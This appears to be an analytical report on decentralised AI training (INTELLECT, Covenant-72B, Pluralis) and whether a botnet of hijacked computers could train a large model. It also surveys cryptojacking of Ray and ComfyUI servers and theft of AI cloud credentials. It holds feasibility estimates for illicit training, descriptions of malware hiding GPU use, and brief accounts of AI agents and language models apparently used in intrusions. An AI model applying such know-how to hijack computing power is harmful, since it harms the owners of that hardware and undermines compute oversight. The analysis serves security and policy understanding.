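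| Chips | Up to 112 H100s | Over 1,700 consumer GPUs | At least 8 B200s per participant | Gaming and workstation cards, L40S data-centre chips, Pluralis's own servers |
| Result | 32.7% on MMLU | Training loss 2.75 | 67.1% on MMLU | Training loss 2.41 |

Prime Intellect approved the participants in INTELLECT-1 in advance, and each node had eight H100s. The nodes trained for about 38 minutes and then spent about 8 minutes exchanging updates. INTELLECT-1 did clearly worse on MMLU than Llama 2 7B, which scored 41.7 per cent, but Meta had trained Llama 2 7B in a data centre with about 1.4 times as much compute. Epoch AI found INTELLECT-1 about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which took a similar amount of compute, and concluded that training over the internet had reduced its quality only modestly.

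More compute doesn't guarantee a better result. Nous Research, another start-up, trained a 40-billion-parameter model called Consilience over the internet on 1.2 trillion tokens, using almost five times the compute of INTELLECT-1. Lidin and colleagues tested a version while the project was still under way, and it scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, no better than guessing.

In 2025, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 with reinforcement learning, starting from QwQ-32B, an already trained model with 32 billion parameters. Contributors' machines generated attempts at problems, and separate training nodes used these to adjust the weights. Contributors could work with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they didn't have to wait for each new version to arrive. Prime Intellect discarded groups of attempts that the model couldn't learn from, so contributors had to generate more. Generating attempts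 took four times as much compute as adjusting the weights.

Epoch AI counts more than 800 nodes in INTELLECT-2. In April, Clark (2025) found 18 contributors in America, Australia and northern Europe. Either many more joined later or some owners ran dozens of nodes each. Its base model, QwQ-32B, needs 64 GB at two bytes per weight, twice the memory of an RTX 5090, so an ordinary gaming computer could have run only a compressed copy. Prime Intellect went back to a centralised setup for INTELLECT-3, a larger project that also relied on reinforcement learning.

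Covenant-72B is a much stronger model than INTELLECT-1. Covenant AI began training it on 12 September 2025, according to the developer's *Checkpoint-One*. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval, and a system built on the Bittensor blockchain rewarded participants for useful work.

Strangers who are paid for computation may cheat, so software called Gauntlet applies a participant's update to the model and measures whether the model gets better at predicting a small sample of text. It also checks whether the update helps more with the text assigned to that participant than with other text. If the update doesn't, the participant may have copied someone else's work and gets a negative score. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and Gauntlet selected 16.9 of them.

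This setup had central points of control, even though it had no owner in the usual sense. Whoever ran the validator, the program that scored the updates, influenced whose work counted. Cloudflare, a US company, could have interrupted the run by closing the storage accounts that participants used to exchange updates.

Covenant AI expected every participant to have at least eight B200s, data-centre chips a generation newer than the H100. Seventeen participants with eight chips each would have 136 B200s in total, the size of a modest cluster. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Jensen Huang compared the project to a "modern folding@home for AI", after the network of volunteers who lend their computers to protein research. The comparison fits the open participation but not the hardware. In one 20-minute round, a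 participant trained on about 11.8 million tokens. An RTX 5090 running at 30 per cent of its peak speed would need more than 22 hours to do the same, even if the model fitted into its memory.

Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds per round, so the chips spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing. They give limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but these don't fit the other figures. Each participant had to download nearly 20 updates of 2 GB each, which takes about ten minutes at 500 megabits per second and about 75 seconds at 500 megabytes per second. The limits were probably in megabytes, which would make the connections eight times faster than stated and much faster than most home connections. Even at the stated speeds, the chips would have spent about 60 per cent of the time computing. For a model of this size, a home computer's memory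 and speed are therefore bigger obstacles than its connection.

On MMLU, Covenant-72B scored slightly higher than Meta's Llama 2 70B (65.6 per cent) and the LLM360 project's 65-billion-parameter model, K2 (65.5 per cent). It did worse than both on two tests of everyday reasoning, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. After further training for conversation, it solved more competition mathematics problems than the chat version of either model, but fewer school mathematics problems than K2's chat version (63.9 per cent against 79.0 per cent).

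Llama 2 70B took almost twice as much compute as Covenant-72B. Covenant AI had newer and better-filtered web text, so the difference doesn't show that training over the internet is more efficient. Covenant-72B's last 14 billion training tokens, which included more instructions, code and mathematics, may also have helped. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports an earlier test in which the model scored 61.1 per cent on MMLU after about a trillion tokens. Covenant-72B caught up with Llama 2, a good open-weight model, more than two and a half years after Llama 2's release in 2023.

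About 200 H100s in a data centre could do the same amount of computation in 90 days, at a cost of about $900,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Anyone who only wants a model like Covenant-72B could train one more easily on rented data-centre chips, or download one of the many better open-weight models for free.

### Runs on gaming cards

Volunteers have also trained models on weaker machines. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an early example in which a community completed a training run in 22 days on consumer hardware. The same run would have taken more than three months on a server with eight V100s, an older data-centre chip. Every node needed a copy of the whole model, so the model had to be small.

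Pluralis removed that restriction in Node-0 by splitting the model's layers between nodes. Many of the 303 volunteers had connections slower than 100 megabits per second, and machines often failed in the middle of an exchange. Sometimes a node could average its updates with only a tenth of its peers. The other nodes kept training without the missing machines, and the training loss, which measures errors in predicting text, stayed close to that of a comparison run in a data centre.

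However, the training used very little computation. Only 78 volunteers contributed more than 10¹⁸ FLOP each, an amount an RTX 5090 can do in about four and a half hours at 30 per cent of its peak speed. More than 1,700 consumer GPUs took part at some point during the roughly three weeks of training, but three H100s could have done the same work in that time.

Pluralis-8B, which ran from 14 May to 23 June 2026, was a run about 19 times as large. Nodes with the same layers no longer waited for each other after every step. Every 20 steps they averaged 5 per cent of their weights in the background, so each weight was averaged once every 400 steps. A node had often trained further by the time an average arrived, so it shifted its current weights by the difference between the average and its own earlier values. Replacing the weights with the average would have discarded what the node had learned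 in the meantime.

Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Around step 40,000, many disappeared at once and the training loss rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps. In smaller experiments, Avraham and colleagues found that the model's performance dropped only when fewer than about 85 per cent of the nodes took part in the averaging. The Pluralis-8B run processed 63 per cent as many tokens per unit of peak chip speed as a comparable run on H100s.

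The training loss was slightly higher than that of a shorter comparison run in a data centre at the point where the shorter run ended. Both runs used the same restricted design and partial averaging, so the small gap is evidence that training can cope with unreliable machines. It doesn't measure how much the traffic-saving methods reduce quality.

Avraham and colleagues describe the 330 outside nodes as mostly consumer GPUs, but few of the machines resembled an ordinary home computer. Pluralis required 24 GB of graphics memory, 80 GB of main memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second. Fifty-five per cent of the nodes had RTX 4090 or RTX 5090 gaming cards, and the rest had workstation cards or L40S data-centre chips. By late June, the L40S was the most common chip. Half the nodes had more than 500 GB of main memory, which is typical of servers. Many contributors probably rented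 their machines or ran them professionally. Most computers that a botnet could infect would not meet Pluralis's requirements.

Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power. It ran the model's first and last stages, which held 12 of the 32 layers, entirely on 24 of its own nodes, and added four nodes to each of the five middle stages. The 24 nodes had an average peak speed of about 504 trillion FLOP/s. If its other 20 nodes were equally fast, Pluralis provided about 56 per cent of the run's total peak speed. About 30 H100s could have done the whole run in the same 40 days.

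Pluralis limited the run to about 60 outside nodes at a time, and never admitted 404 of the 612 internet addresses that sent requests to join. A larger run could have used more of them, but even 612 is very few compared with the hundreds of millions of graphics chips in homes.

A central service, the Authorizer, decided who could join, assigned each machine to a stage and checked that its software was unmodified. Pluralis could exclude a machine or a person. An outside contributor with a single node had only one part of the model. Pluralis must have had the complete weights, because it had machines in every stage and saved copies of the model every 500 steps, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has them.

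### Larger models since Covenant-72B

Several groups have since announced models with more parameters. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes an early run by the company Macrocosmos, using a model with 100 billion parameters split into 16 stages. The run reached about 65 per cent of the speed of a comparable data-centre setup. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls it the largest decentralised run announced so far and says it used 48 standalone A100 GPUs in five US data centres.

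Those chips are far too few to train such a model fully. At 30 per cent of their peak speed, 48 A100s perform about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. They would need more than three years to match the compute of Covenant-72B, and over eight years to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, a usual amount for that size. Covenant-72B was the larger training run, although Orion-100B has more parameters. Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* that the developer Jon Durbin trained a model with 176 billion parameters on four nodes connected by the internet. The size of that model is also a poor guide to how much it was trained, because the experiment demonstrated a technique and did not produce a finished model.

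Teutonic, the successor to the project behind Covenant-72B, has the most ambitious plan, a model with a trillion parameters. The Covenant team left Bittensor in April 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live* reports that a developer known as Const then set up Teutonic and announced the trillion-parameter model. Participants compete to improve on the current best model, and the winner collects the rewards. By August 2026 Teutonic had produced a model with 10 billion parameters, a hundredth of the planned number, which is described in Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*.

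Clark predicted in April 2025 that a run with 70 to 100 billion parameters would begin by that December, and Covenant-72B fitted the forecast. Clark also counted INTELLECT-2 as fulfilling an earlier prediction of a 30-billion-parameter run, although Prime Intellect had started from a model that was already trained. Parameter counts alone can therefore make progress look faster than it is.

### Whether internet training can catch up

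In December 2025, when Epoch AI estimated the thousandfold gap to the largest frontier models, internet runs had been growing by a factor of 20 a year and frontier runs by a factor of 5. The gap was therefore shrinking by a factor of 4 a year. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up after

log 1,000 / log 4 ≈ 5.0 years

Epoch AI gives five and a half years, which would fit a gap that shrinks by a factor of about 3.5 a year. The two figures correspond to the end of 2030 and the middle of 2031.

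The result depends heavily on the growth rate. Epoch AI derives the annual factor of 20 from a 600,000-fold increase since 2020, which is right if the increase took about four and a half years. If it took five, the factor is only 14 and catching up takes six and a half years. Growth from a low starting point may also be a poor guide to future growth. Between INTELLECT-1 in December 2024 and the report on Covenant-72B in March 2026, the compute of the leading runs grew about eightfold, or roughly fivefold a year. If frontier runs also grow fivefold a year, the gap stays the same. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, and one well-funded project could change the growth rate, but these runs don't support a factor of 20.

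The gap is smaller for models that need less compute than the largest ones. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, uses about 210 times as much compute as Covenant-72B did. If the gap shrank by a factor of 4 a year, it would close in a little under four years.

Epoch AI's main doubt is whether a decentralised project can gather enough chips. Many of the world's AI chips may stand idle for long periods, but such a project can attract only a fraction of them. Frontier companies have little reason to join because they can build more efficient data centres, which leaves small companies and their supporters to take part.

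The batch sizes and times that Lidin and colleagues report imply that the network behind Covenant-72B had an effective speed of about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, less than 1/4,000 of a frontier data centre's. Epoch AI's estimate of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 1/300 of a frontier data centre's speed, looks far too high, because at that speed the whole run would have taken less than a week. To complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, Covenant AI would have needed about 3,200 participants with eight B200s each, instead of 17. If adding nodes reduces efficiency as much as Epoch AI extrapolates, a network of that size would need almost five times as much computation as a data centre to train a model of the same quality.

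To estimate an upper limit for internet runs, Epoch AI looks at past networks that attracted many hardware owners, such as Folding@home and Bitcoin. Bitcoin's machines and buildings are worth about $30 billion, which would buy an AI site of about a gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that internet runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their current compute, and that the present growth rate could last three to six years. But by its own figures, compute grows by a factor of 20 a year, so runs would reach those limits in 1.3 to 2.8 years. Growth would then have to slow before the five years needed to catch up had passed.

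Decentralised AI projects would also find it hard to attract hardware the way Bitcoin does. Bitcoin miners own specialised machines that are of no use for AI or most other work. The owner of a B200 can rent it to an AI company, and rents have risen this year. A decentralised project has to match that income or find chips that nobody else wants, and it gets less training out of each chip than a data centre does.

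Epoch AI therefore doesn't expect training over the internet to catch up this decade. It does expect such projects to produce larger open-weight models that remain some distance behind the frontier. These models would escape rules that depend on finding large data centres.

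## Folding@home as a measure of what a botnet of home computers could train

Volunteers in the Folding@home project lend their computers to researchers who simulate how proteins move. Epoch AI calls it the largest collaborative computing project to date. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Its machines were much like those in a botnet of home computers, so that speed is a useful starting point for estimating what such a botnet could train.

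### How the volunteers' computers shared the work

Vijay Pande's laboratory at Stanford University launched Folding@home in 2000. According to *Folding@home* (Voelz, Pande and Bowman, 2023), the idea came from Napster, a service for sharing music files directly between users. No supercomputer of the time could simulate even a small protein for as long as it takes to fold. Pande's group treated such a protein as having two states, unfolded and folded, with a barrier between them that it crosses at a random moment. Many short simulations can then replace a long one. If a protein takes 10 microseconds to fold on average, a thousand simulations of 0.1 microseconds each should include about ten foldings.

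The shortcut works less well for proteins that pass through intermediate states, because a short simulation may end before the protein has crossed every barrier. From 2004, the group therefore used the short simulations to map the shapes a protein can take and the probability of moving from one to another.

A volunteer's computer downloads a piece of a simulation, works on it alone for tens of minutes to a few days, and sends back the result. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2020) explain in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* that the computer has no contact with the project's servers while it works.

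About 30,000 devices were taking part at the start of 2020. Folding@home's *2020 in review, and happy new year 2021!* reported that over 400,000 more joined in the two weeks after the project announced its first coronavirus simulations, and the total soon passed a million. The servers struggled until several technology companies helped expand them. By mid-April, results were arriving at about 6 TB an hour. Tom's Hardware's *Folding@Home Now More Powerful Than Top 500 Supercomputers Combined* reported that the project couldn't prepare enough work to keep all the computers busy, so part of the record speed was unused capacity.

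### Why 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is too high

Epoch AI converts the record into a training run of 100 days:

2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is a fifth of 10²⁶ FLOP and similar to the compute used to train GPT-4 and Llama 3. Kryś and colleagues warn against assuming that Folding@home's speed would carry over directly to AI, and the way the project counts operations supports their warning.

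Folding@home's *FLOPS* describes two ways of counting operations. The "native" count treats an exponential function on a graphics chip as one operation, while the "x86" count treats it as 20, because an ordinary processor would need about that many. Overall, the x86 count for graphics chips is about twice the native count. *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (Shilov, 2020) reports that on 25 March 2020 the project's computers ran at 768 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by the native count and 1,555 × 10¹⁵ by the x86 count. The April record is almost certainly an x86 figure, because the project used that count for its March announcement. The native count is the better guide to AI training, because neural networks mostly use multiplications and additions.

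The March figures also included every computer that had returned a result in the previous 50 days. Someone who tried the program once and then deleted it would have counted for weeks. Zimmerman and colleagues later used a window of three days and found about 280,000 graphics chips and 4.8 million processor cores at the peak. They assumed a native speed of 1.672 × 10¹² FLOP/s per graphics chip and 1.27 × 10¹⁰ per core, which gives

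280,000 × 1.672 × 10¹² + 4,800,000 × 1.27 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 5.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

A hundred days at that speed would yield 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of Epoch AI's figure. The assumed speeds are deliberately low. A GTX 980, a gaming card from 2014, has a theoretical peak speed three times as high.

A network of the same size would be much faster today. Protein simulations mostly use 32-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses 16-bit numbers, for which newer cards have special circuits. An RTX 5070 running at 30 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed is about 11 times as fast as the average graphics chip in Zimmerman and colleagues' estimate.

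The larger obstacle is that training doesn't split into independent pieces. Even Folding@home did some of its work in a data centre. To study the coronavirus's spike protein, Zimmerman and colleagues first ran 22 short simulations on Microsoft's Azure cloud, used the results to choose better starting points, and repeated this 22 times. The volunteers' computers then ran more than 50 times as much simulation, none of which had to wait for other results. A training run consists entirely of rounds that depend on each other, and Covenant-72B needed several thousand of them even with infrequent exchanges between computers.

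A long training run would also need the volunteers to stay. In *Historical TFLOPS stats* (2025), a discussion on the project's forum, regular contributor muziqaz recalled that people joined enthusiastically for a month and left when their electricity bills arrived. Another contributor put the number of active users in recent years at 8,000 to 12,000. By the end of October 2025, Folding@home had a native speed of 12.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, less than 2 per cent of its speed on 25 March 2020.

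### An estimate for 100,000 hijacked gaming computers

A botnet doesn't depend on volunteers' enthusiasm, but its operator would have to find and infect every machine. All the inputs in this estimate are assumptions.

| Input | Assumed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Infected gaming computers | 100,000 | A round number; the largest known botnets are bigger, but consist of other devices |
| Peak speed of each | 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | Slightly slower than an RTX 5070, but faster than many cards in homes |
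| Share of peak speed used | 30% | Epoch AI's figure for a large data centre, so optimistic for homes |
| Share of time available | 25% | Six hours a day |
| Length of the run | 100 days | The same as in Epoch AI's calculation for Folding@home |

Multiplied together, they give

100,000 × 5 × 10¹³ × 0.3 × 0.25 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

About 1,260 H100s could do this much computation in the same time. The total is almost seven times the compute used to train Covenant-72B and about 3 per cent of 10²⁶ FLOP.

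Training also becomes less efficient as more nodes take part. With a quarter of the computers online at any moment, an average of 25,000 would contribute to each round. If efficiency keeps falling as Epoch AI extrapolates, the operator would lose a factor of

1.5^(log 25,000 / log 8) ≈ 7.2

The botnet's output would then be equivalent to 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP in a single data centre. By the same formula, spreading Covenant-72B's training over 17 nodes reduced its useful compute by a factor of only about 1.7, from 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to about 2.8 × 10²³. The botnet would therefore have 1.6 times as much useful compute as Covenant-72B.

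| Infected computers | Raw compute | After the loss from many nodes | Compared with Covenant-72B | Compared with a run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 7 × 10²² FLOP | A quarter | 1/1,400 |
| 100,000 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.6 times | 1/220 |
| 1 million | 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10 times | 1/35 |

Ten times as many computers provide only about 6.4 times as much useful compute. A botnet operator would need roughly 80 million infected gaming computers to match a data-centre training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. That is equivalent to two in every five home graphics chips, if there are 200 million of them.

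The loss is the most uncertain part of the calculation. With no loss at all, a hundred thousand computers would still fall far short of 10²⁶ FLOP, but a million would get almost a third of the way. A botnet of a hundred thousand home computers therefore can't come close to a frontier run. Whether a million could depends on the losses and on the obstacles that the calculation leaves out.

Renting about 175 H100s for 100 days would provide the same useful compute, 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, for $840,000 at $2 per chip-hour or about $1.1 million at current prices. Someone able to take over 100,000 gaming computers without being caught would probably find it easier to rent chips with stolen money, or to hijack data-centre chips, as criminals have already done.

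### Memory, slow uploads and missing machines

The estimate counts only arithmetic, but memory is a tighter limit. Arizona State University's *Top computers* ranks the machines in NumberFields@home, a volunteer mathematics project. Its top entries include an RTX 4070 SUPER with about 12 GB of memory and an RTX 4070 Ti SUPER with about 16 GB. An RTX 3060 Ti with 8 GB appears further down the list. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 12 GB card can train a model with at most 750 million parameters, even if nothing else takes up memory.

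An operator who gave each computer a full copy of such a small model couldn't make good use of 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the 6ND formula, using it all would mean training the model on 720 trillion tokens, almost 50 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. The model's small size would limit its abilities long before training reached that many tokens.

A common rule is to use about 20 tokens per parameter, which would suit a much larger model:

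N = √(3.2 × 10²⁴ / 120) ≈ 160 billion parameters

Training this model takes about 2.6 TB of memory, equal to the memory of 220 graphics cards with 12 GB each. Each copy of the model would therefore have to be split across a chain of at least 220 homes, and it can't train if any of those homes is missing.

Home computers go offline often. Outside nodes in the Pluralis-8B run stayed for about four days on average. If hijacked computers stayed online for six hours at a time, a chain of 220 would lose one about every 100 seconds. Covenant AI always had slightly more participants than it needed, so it could replace any who left. A botnet could keep spare machines too, but they would add nothing to the training while they waited, and each would have to receive the missing part of the model before it could help.

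Upload speed also limits a chain of this kind. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model of about this size, represents each token with 12,288 numbers. At the assumed speeds, a chain would process about 3,300 tokens per second, and each computer in the middle would have to send that many numbers per token both forwards and backwards. At 16 bits per number, that is about 1.3 gigabits per second, more than 20 times a typical home upload speed. Pluralis's compression could in principle reduce the traffic enough, but the model in its largest run was only about a twentieth of this size.

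### Faulty and false results

If a piece of work fails, Folding@home loses only that piece and can send it to another computer. In training, however, a faulty update changes weights that all the machines share. Home computers make some errors by accident, for instance when their owners run the chips faster than the manufacturer intended.

Besides testing updates on samples of text, Lidin and colleagues defended Covenant-72B in two other ways. The software scaled each update relative to the median size, so that one large update couldn't dominate the average. It also kept a ranking of participants over time, which helped because they earned money for useful work and so had a reason to stay honest.

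Security researchers often let malware infect machines they control so that they can study it. If they found a training botnet, they could send it updates that looked normal but damaged the model. To catch these, the operator would have to test updates from 25,000 computers, compared with about 24 per round in Covenant-72B, on hardware that could run the whole model. At two bytes per weight, a model with 160 billion parameters takes up 320 GB, the combined memory of four H100s. This hardware is affordable, but it would give investigators a central machine to look for.

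### What owners would notice

The owner of a hijacked computer might not notice the training on their electricity bill. An RTX 5070 draws up to 250 watts, so six hours of training a day would use about 45 kilowatt-hours a month. That costs about $8 at an assumed price of 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. Running the card day and night would raise the cost to over $30 a month. Folding@home lost volunteers because of their electricity bills, even though they had agreed to pay them.

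Owners would first notice loud fans, a warm room and games that no longer ran smoothly. Training a large model would fill most of a graphics card's memory and leave too little for a modern game. The malware could therefore run only while the computer was on and nobody was playing, so running for six hours a day looks optimistic. People who buy gaming cards also tend to know how fast their games should run, and many have software that shows the card's temperature and workload.

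Most owners would remove the malware once they found it. If that happened after a month on average, the operator would have to infect more than 300,000 further computers over 100 days to keep the botnet at 100,000. Each new infection would also give antivirus companies another chance to find the program and block it everywhere. A volunteer project has none of these problems, because its participants install the software themselves and know why their computers are busy.

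### Large botnets of routers and cameras

Some botnets contain hundreds of thousands of devices, but the best-documented recent ones have very little hardware that could train AI. *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), by the British cyber security agency (NCSC) and partners from nine other countries, reports that the networks used by hackers linked to China consist mainly of home and small-office routers, along with other internet-connected devices.

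One of these networks, Raptor Train, infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024, including routers, web cameras, video recorders, firewalls and storage devices. The Chinese company Integrity Technology Group managed it, and the FBI also held the company responsible for intrusions attributed to the hacking group Flax Typhoon. Another group, Volt Typhoon, used the KV Botnet, which consisted mainly of Cisco and NetGear routers so old that their manufacturers no longer fixed security flaws.

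Zimmerman and colleagues' figure for a processor core gives a rough upper limit on Raptor Train's computing power. If each device were as fast as one core of a home computer, which is generous for a router or a camera, the network would have a speed of

200,000 × 1.27 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

Three H100s have a higher peak speed. The devices also have far too little memory for a useful language model.

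The operators send their traffic through several infected devices, the last of them near the target, so that an attack seems to come from an ordinary household. This does not require fast chips. An old router works well because it is always on, rarely gets updates and its owner hardly ever looks at it. Gaming computers are on for fewer hours and usually install updates automatically, and their owners pay attention to them.

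Such networks can also survive heavy losses. The JDY botnet began as part of the KV Botnet and had only about 650 devices left in January 2024, around the time the US government took down the KV part. By June 2026 it had more than 1,500, which its operators used to search the internet for vulnerable systems, according to *JDY Botnet Evolves After KV Takedown, Targets Military Networks* (Paganini, 2026). Such a search works with any number of devices, though it takes longer with fewer. A training run that lost most of its machines, however, would stop if the remaining ones couldn't hold the model.

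Raptor Train's make-up shows that the number of devices in a botnet is almost useless for judging whether it could train a model. It doesn't rule out a large botnet of gaming computers, because these examples come from spying, and criminals also infect ordinary computers, for instance to mine cryptocurrency.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

Hijacked computers would be more useful for work that divides into independent tasks, as Folding@home's does. In reinforcement learning, they could generate attempts at problems, and if a computer went offline, only its unfinished attempts would be lost.

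Each computer's copy of the model still has to fit into memory. At two bytes per parameter, a 12 GB graphics card can hold fewer than 6 billion parameters, or several times as many with stronger compression. Sending a new 10 GB copy to 25,000 computers would require 250 TB of transfers. In April 2020, Folding@home received results at 6 TB an hour. At that rate, distributing each new version of the model would take more than 40 hours.

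The operator would also need a proper cluster to adjust the weights. At INTELLECT-2's four-to-one ratio of generating attempts to training, hijacked computers could let the operator do up to five times as much reinforcement learning as with the cluster alone. The quality of the result is also uncertain. Kryś and colleagues point to tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they couldn't tell whether the decentralised setup was the cause.

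Inference is the easiest case, because the computers don't need to exchange data with each other or use a central cluster. The figure of 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't apply to inference, because memory speed usually limits how fast a card generates text. An RTX 5090 running a model with 10 billion parameters has to read 20 GB from memory for each token, so it can produce at most about 90 tokens per second for a single answer. At that rate, it uses less than 1 per cent of its peak arithmetic speed.

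Even so, 25,000 hijacked computers online at a time, each producing 50 tokens per second, would generate more than 100 billion tokens a day. The text would come from small models far weaker than the best ones, but it may be good enough for fraudulent messages or fake social media accounts.

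## Hijacked AI servers and the first advertised AI botnet

Criminals already steal computing power from servers that companies and research labs use for AI. In most known cases they use it to mine cryptocurrency. Their software does calculations for a currency network and earns coins in return, while the company or lab pays for the electricity or the server rental. Like Folding@home's simulations, mining splits into independent pieces, so it suits hijacked machines that may drop out at any time.

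### Ray clusters

Ray is free software that divides AI work among the machines in a cluster. It runs any program it receives without checking who sent it. Its developer, Anyscale, considers this safe because users are supposed to keep Ray on closed internal networks, but many put it on the open internet.

The security company Oligo saw criminals exploit this as early as late 2023 and made it public in March 2024, when a few thousand Ray servers were exposed. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports that more than 200,000 were exposed by November 2025. Oligo confirmed only some of these as vulnerable or compromised, and others were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to study attackers.

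A group using the name IronErn440 ran the 2025 campaign, which may have begun in September 2024. The group looked in particular for NVIDIA's A100 data-centre chips, which cost $3 to $4 an hour to rent and are one generation older than the H100. Its software typically took only about 60 per cent of a cluster's capacity so that the owner's work could continue. On one system, 23.9 GB of graphics memory was in use while Ray's dashboard showed the chips as idle. Several gangs competed for the same clusters, shutting down each other's miners and sometimes the owners' programs.

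One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand machines, and renting it would have cost $3 million to $4 million a year. Even at the higher price, that works out at

$4,000,000 / (1,000 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $0.46 per machine per hour

An A100 alone costs several times as much, so most of these machines can't have had one. If the whole $4 million had paid for A100s at $3 an hour, there would have been about 150. Running at 30 per cent of their peak speed, they would have needed about 13 months to match the compute used to train Covenant-72B. The cluster was valuable to a miner, but too small to train a strong model from scratch.

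The intruders could also see what the clusters were being used for. One server gave access to a 240 GB archive of a company's source code, AI models and datasets. Copying a finished, capable model from such a server is much quicker than training one on it.

The group distributed its software through GitLab and later GitHub, two services where programmers store code. GitLab removed the group's account on 5 November 2025, and the group was active on GitHub by 10 November. After GitHub blocked it on 17 November, the group opened a new account within two hours. GitHub said it had removed the accounts involved, according to CyberScoop's *Hackers turn open-source AI framework into global cryptojacking operation*. Ray still had no patch because Anyscale disputes that there is a flaw to fix.

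A year later, criminals were still getting in the same way. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes cryptocurrency miners installed through an exposed part of Ray. The malware alters the NVIDIA software that reports how busy a chip is.

### ComfyUI and other AI tools

ComfyUI is a free program for generating images with AI models. People often run it on powerful graphics chips, many of them rented from cloud companies. On 12 March 2026, Censys, a company that maps internet-connected devices, found a server where someone was collecting tools for taking over ComfyUI installations. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026), published in April, counted over 1,000 installations that anyone on the internet could reach.

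The number of hijacked servers is less certain. Censys recovered a log of one search that covered about 6,400 internet addresses. The attacker's program found 624 active ComfyUI installations, classified 214 as vulnerable and recorded 97 successful takeovers. Some of the 97 may have been honeypots, which the attacker had run into many times. The total may also have been higher than 97, because the program repeated its search every three to four hours. If each of the 97 servers had one RTX 5090, their combined peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic would have been about that of 20 H100s.

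The hijacked servers mined two currencies, Monero and Conflux. According to The Hacker News, the attacker also prepared them to work as proxies, which pass on other people's internet traffic and hide where it comes from, probably to sell access to them. The malware had code to redirect the earnings of a rival botnet, Hisana, to the attacker. A version from April reserved each NVIDIA chip for the miner, so no other program could use the chip. That helped against rivals, but an owner who could no longer generate images would soon have looked for the reason.

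Attackers have targeted other AI tools in the same way. *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Markovic, 2026) describes PoeLLM, a mining botnet found mostly on servers with AI tools such as Ollama and LiteLLM. Ollama runs open-weight models on the owner's hardware. LiteLLM forwards requests to many companies' models, so it often holds the keys to paid accounts. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) explains that Microsoft researchers had already seen attackers break into LiteLLM servers to steal credentials, and had also found mining on exposed AI systems.

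"AI botnet" can also mean a botnet that AI helps to run. ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) describes a botnet whose operators use an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks by itself, to work on machines they have broken into. The infected machines don't have to supply the computing power for the model.

### Stolen accounts

A thief can use a strong model through stolen cloud credentials, without hijacking any chips. In May 2024 the security company Sysdig described an attack in which someone used such credentials to reach ten AI services. Sysdig's *LLMjacking* named this kind of theft and explained that the thief profits by selling access to the models, while the victim gets the bill.

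NadMesh, a botnet that appeared in early July 2026, searches for exposed AI servers mainly to find such credentials. QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* (2026) concludes from the data the botnet collects that its operator cares less about the servers than about the cloud keys and AI models they give access to. The operator claimed on a dashboard to have 3,811 different keys for Amazon's cloud, according to The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026). It is unknown how many still worked. Of the last 100 records on the dashboard, 41 were lists of AI models, and some of those models appeared to run in the cloud rather than on the infected server.

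Credential theft has since grown in scale. Fadilpašić (2026) describes hackers who broke into 19,000 servers with the help of AI and took more than 50,000 logins within ten days. The victims paid for most of the campaign.

The closest known case to training a model on stolen computing power also began with a stolen account. On 28 November 2025, an intruder found keys to a company's Amazon cloud account in storage the company had left public. Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, suspect that the intruder had help from a language model, partly because the intruder tried to reach accounts with made-up numbers such as 123456789012.

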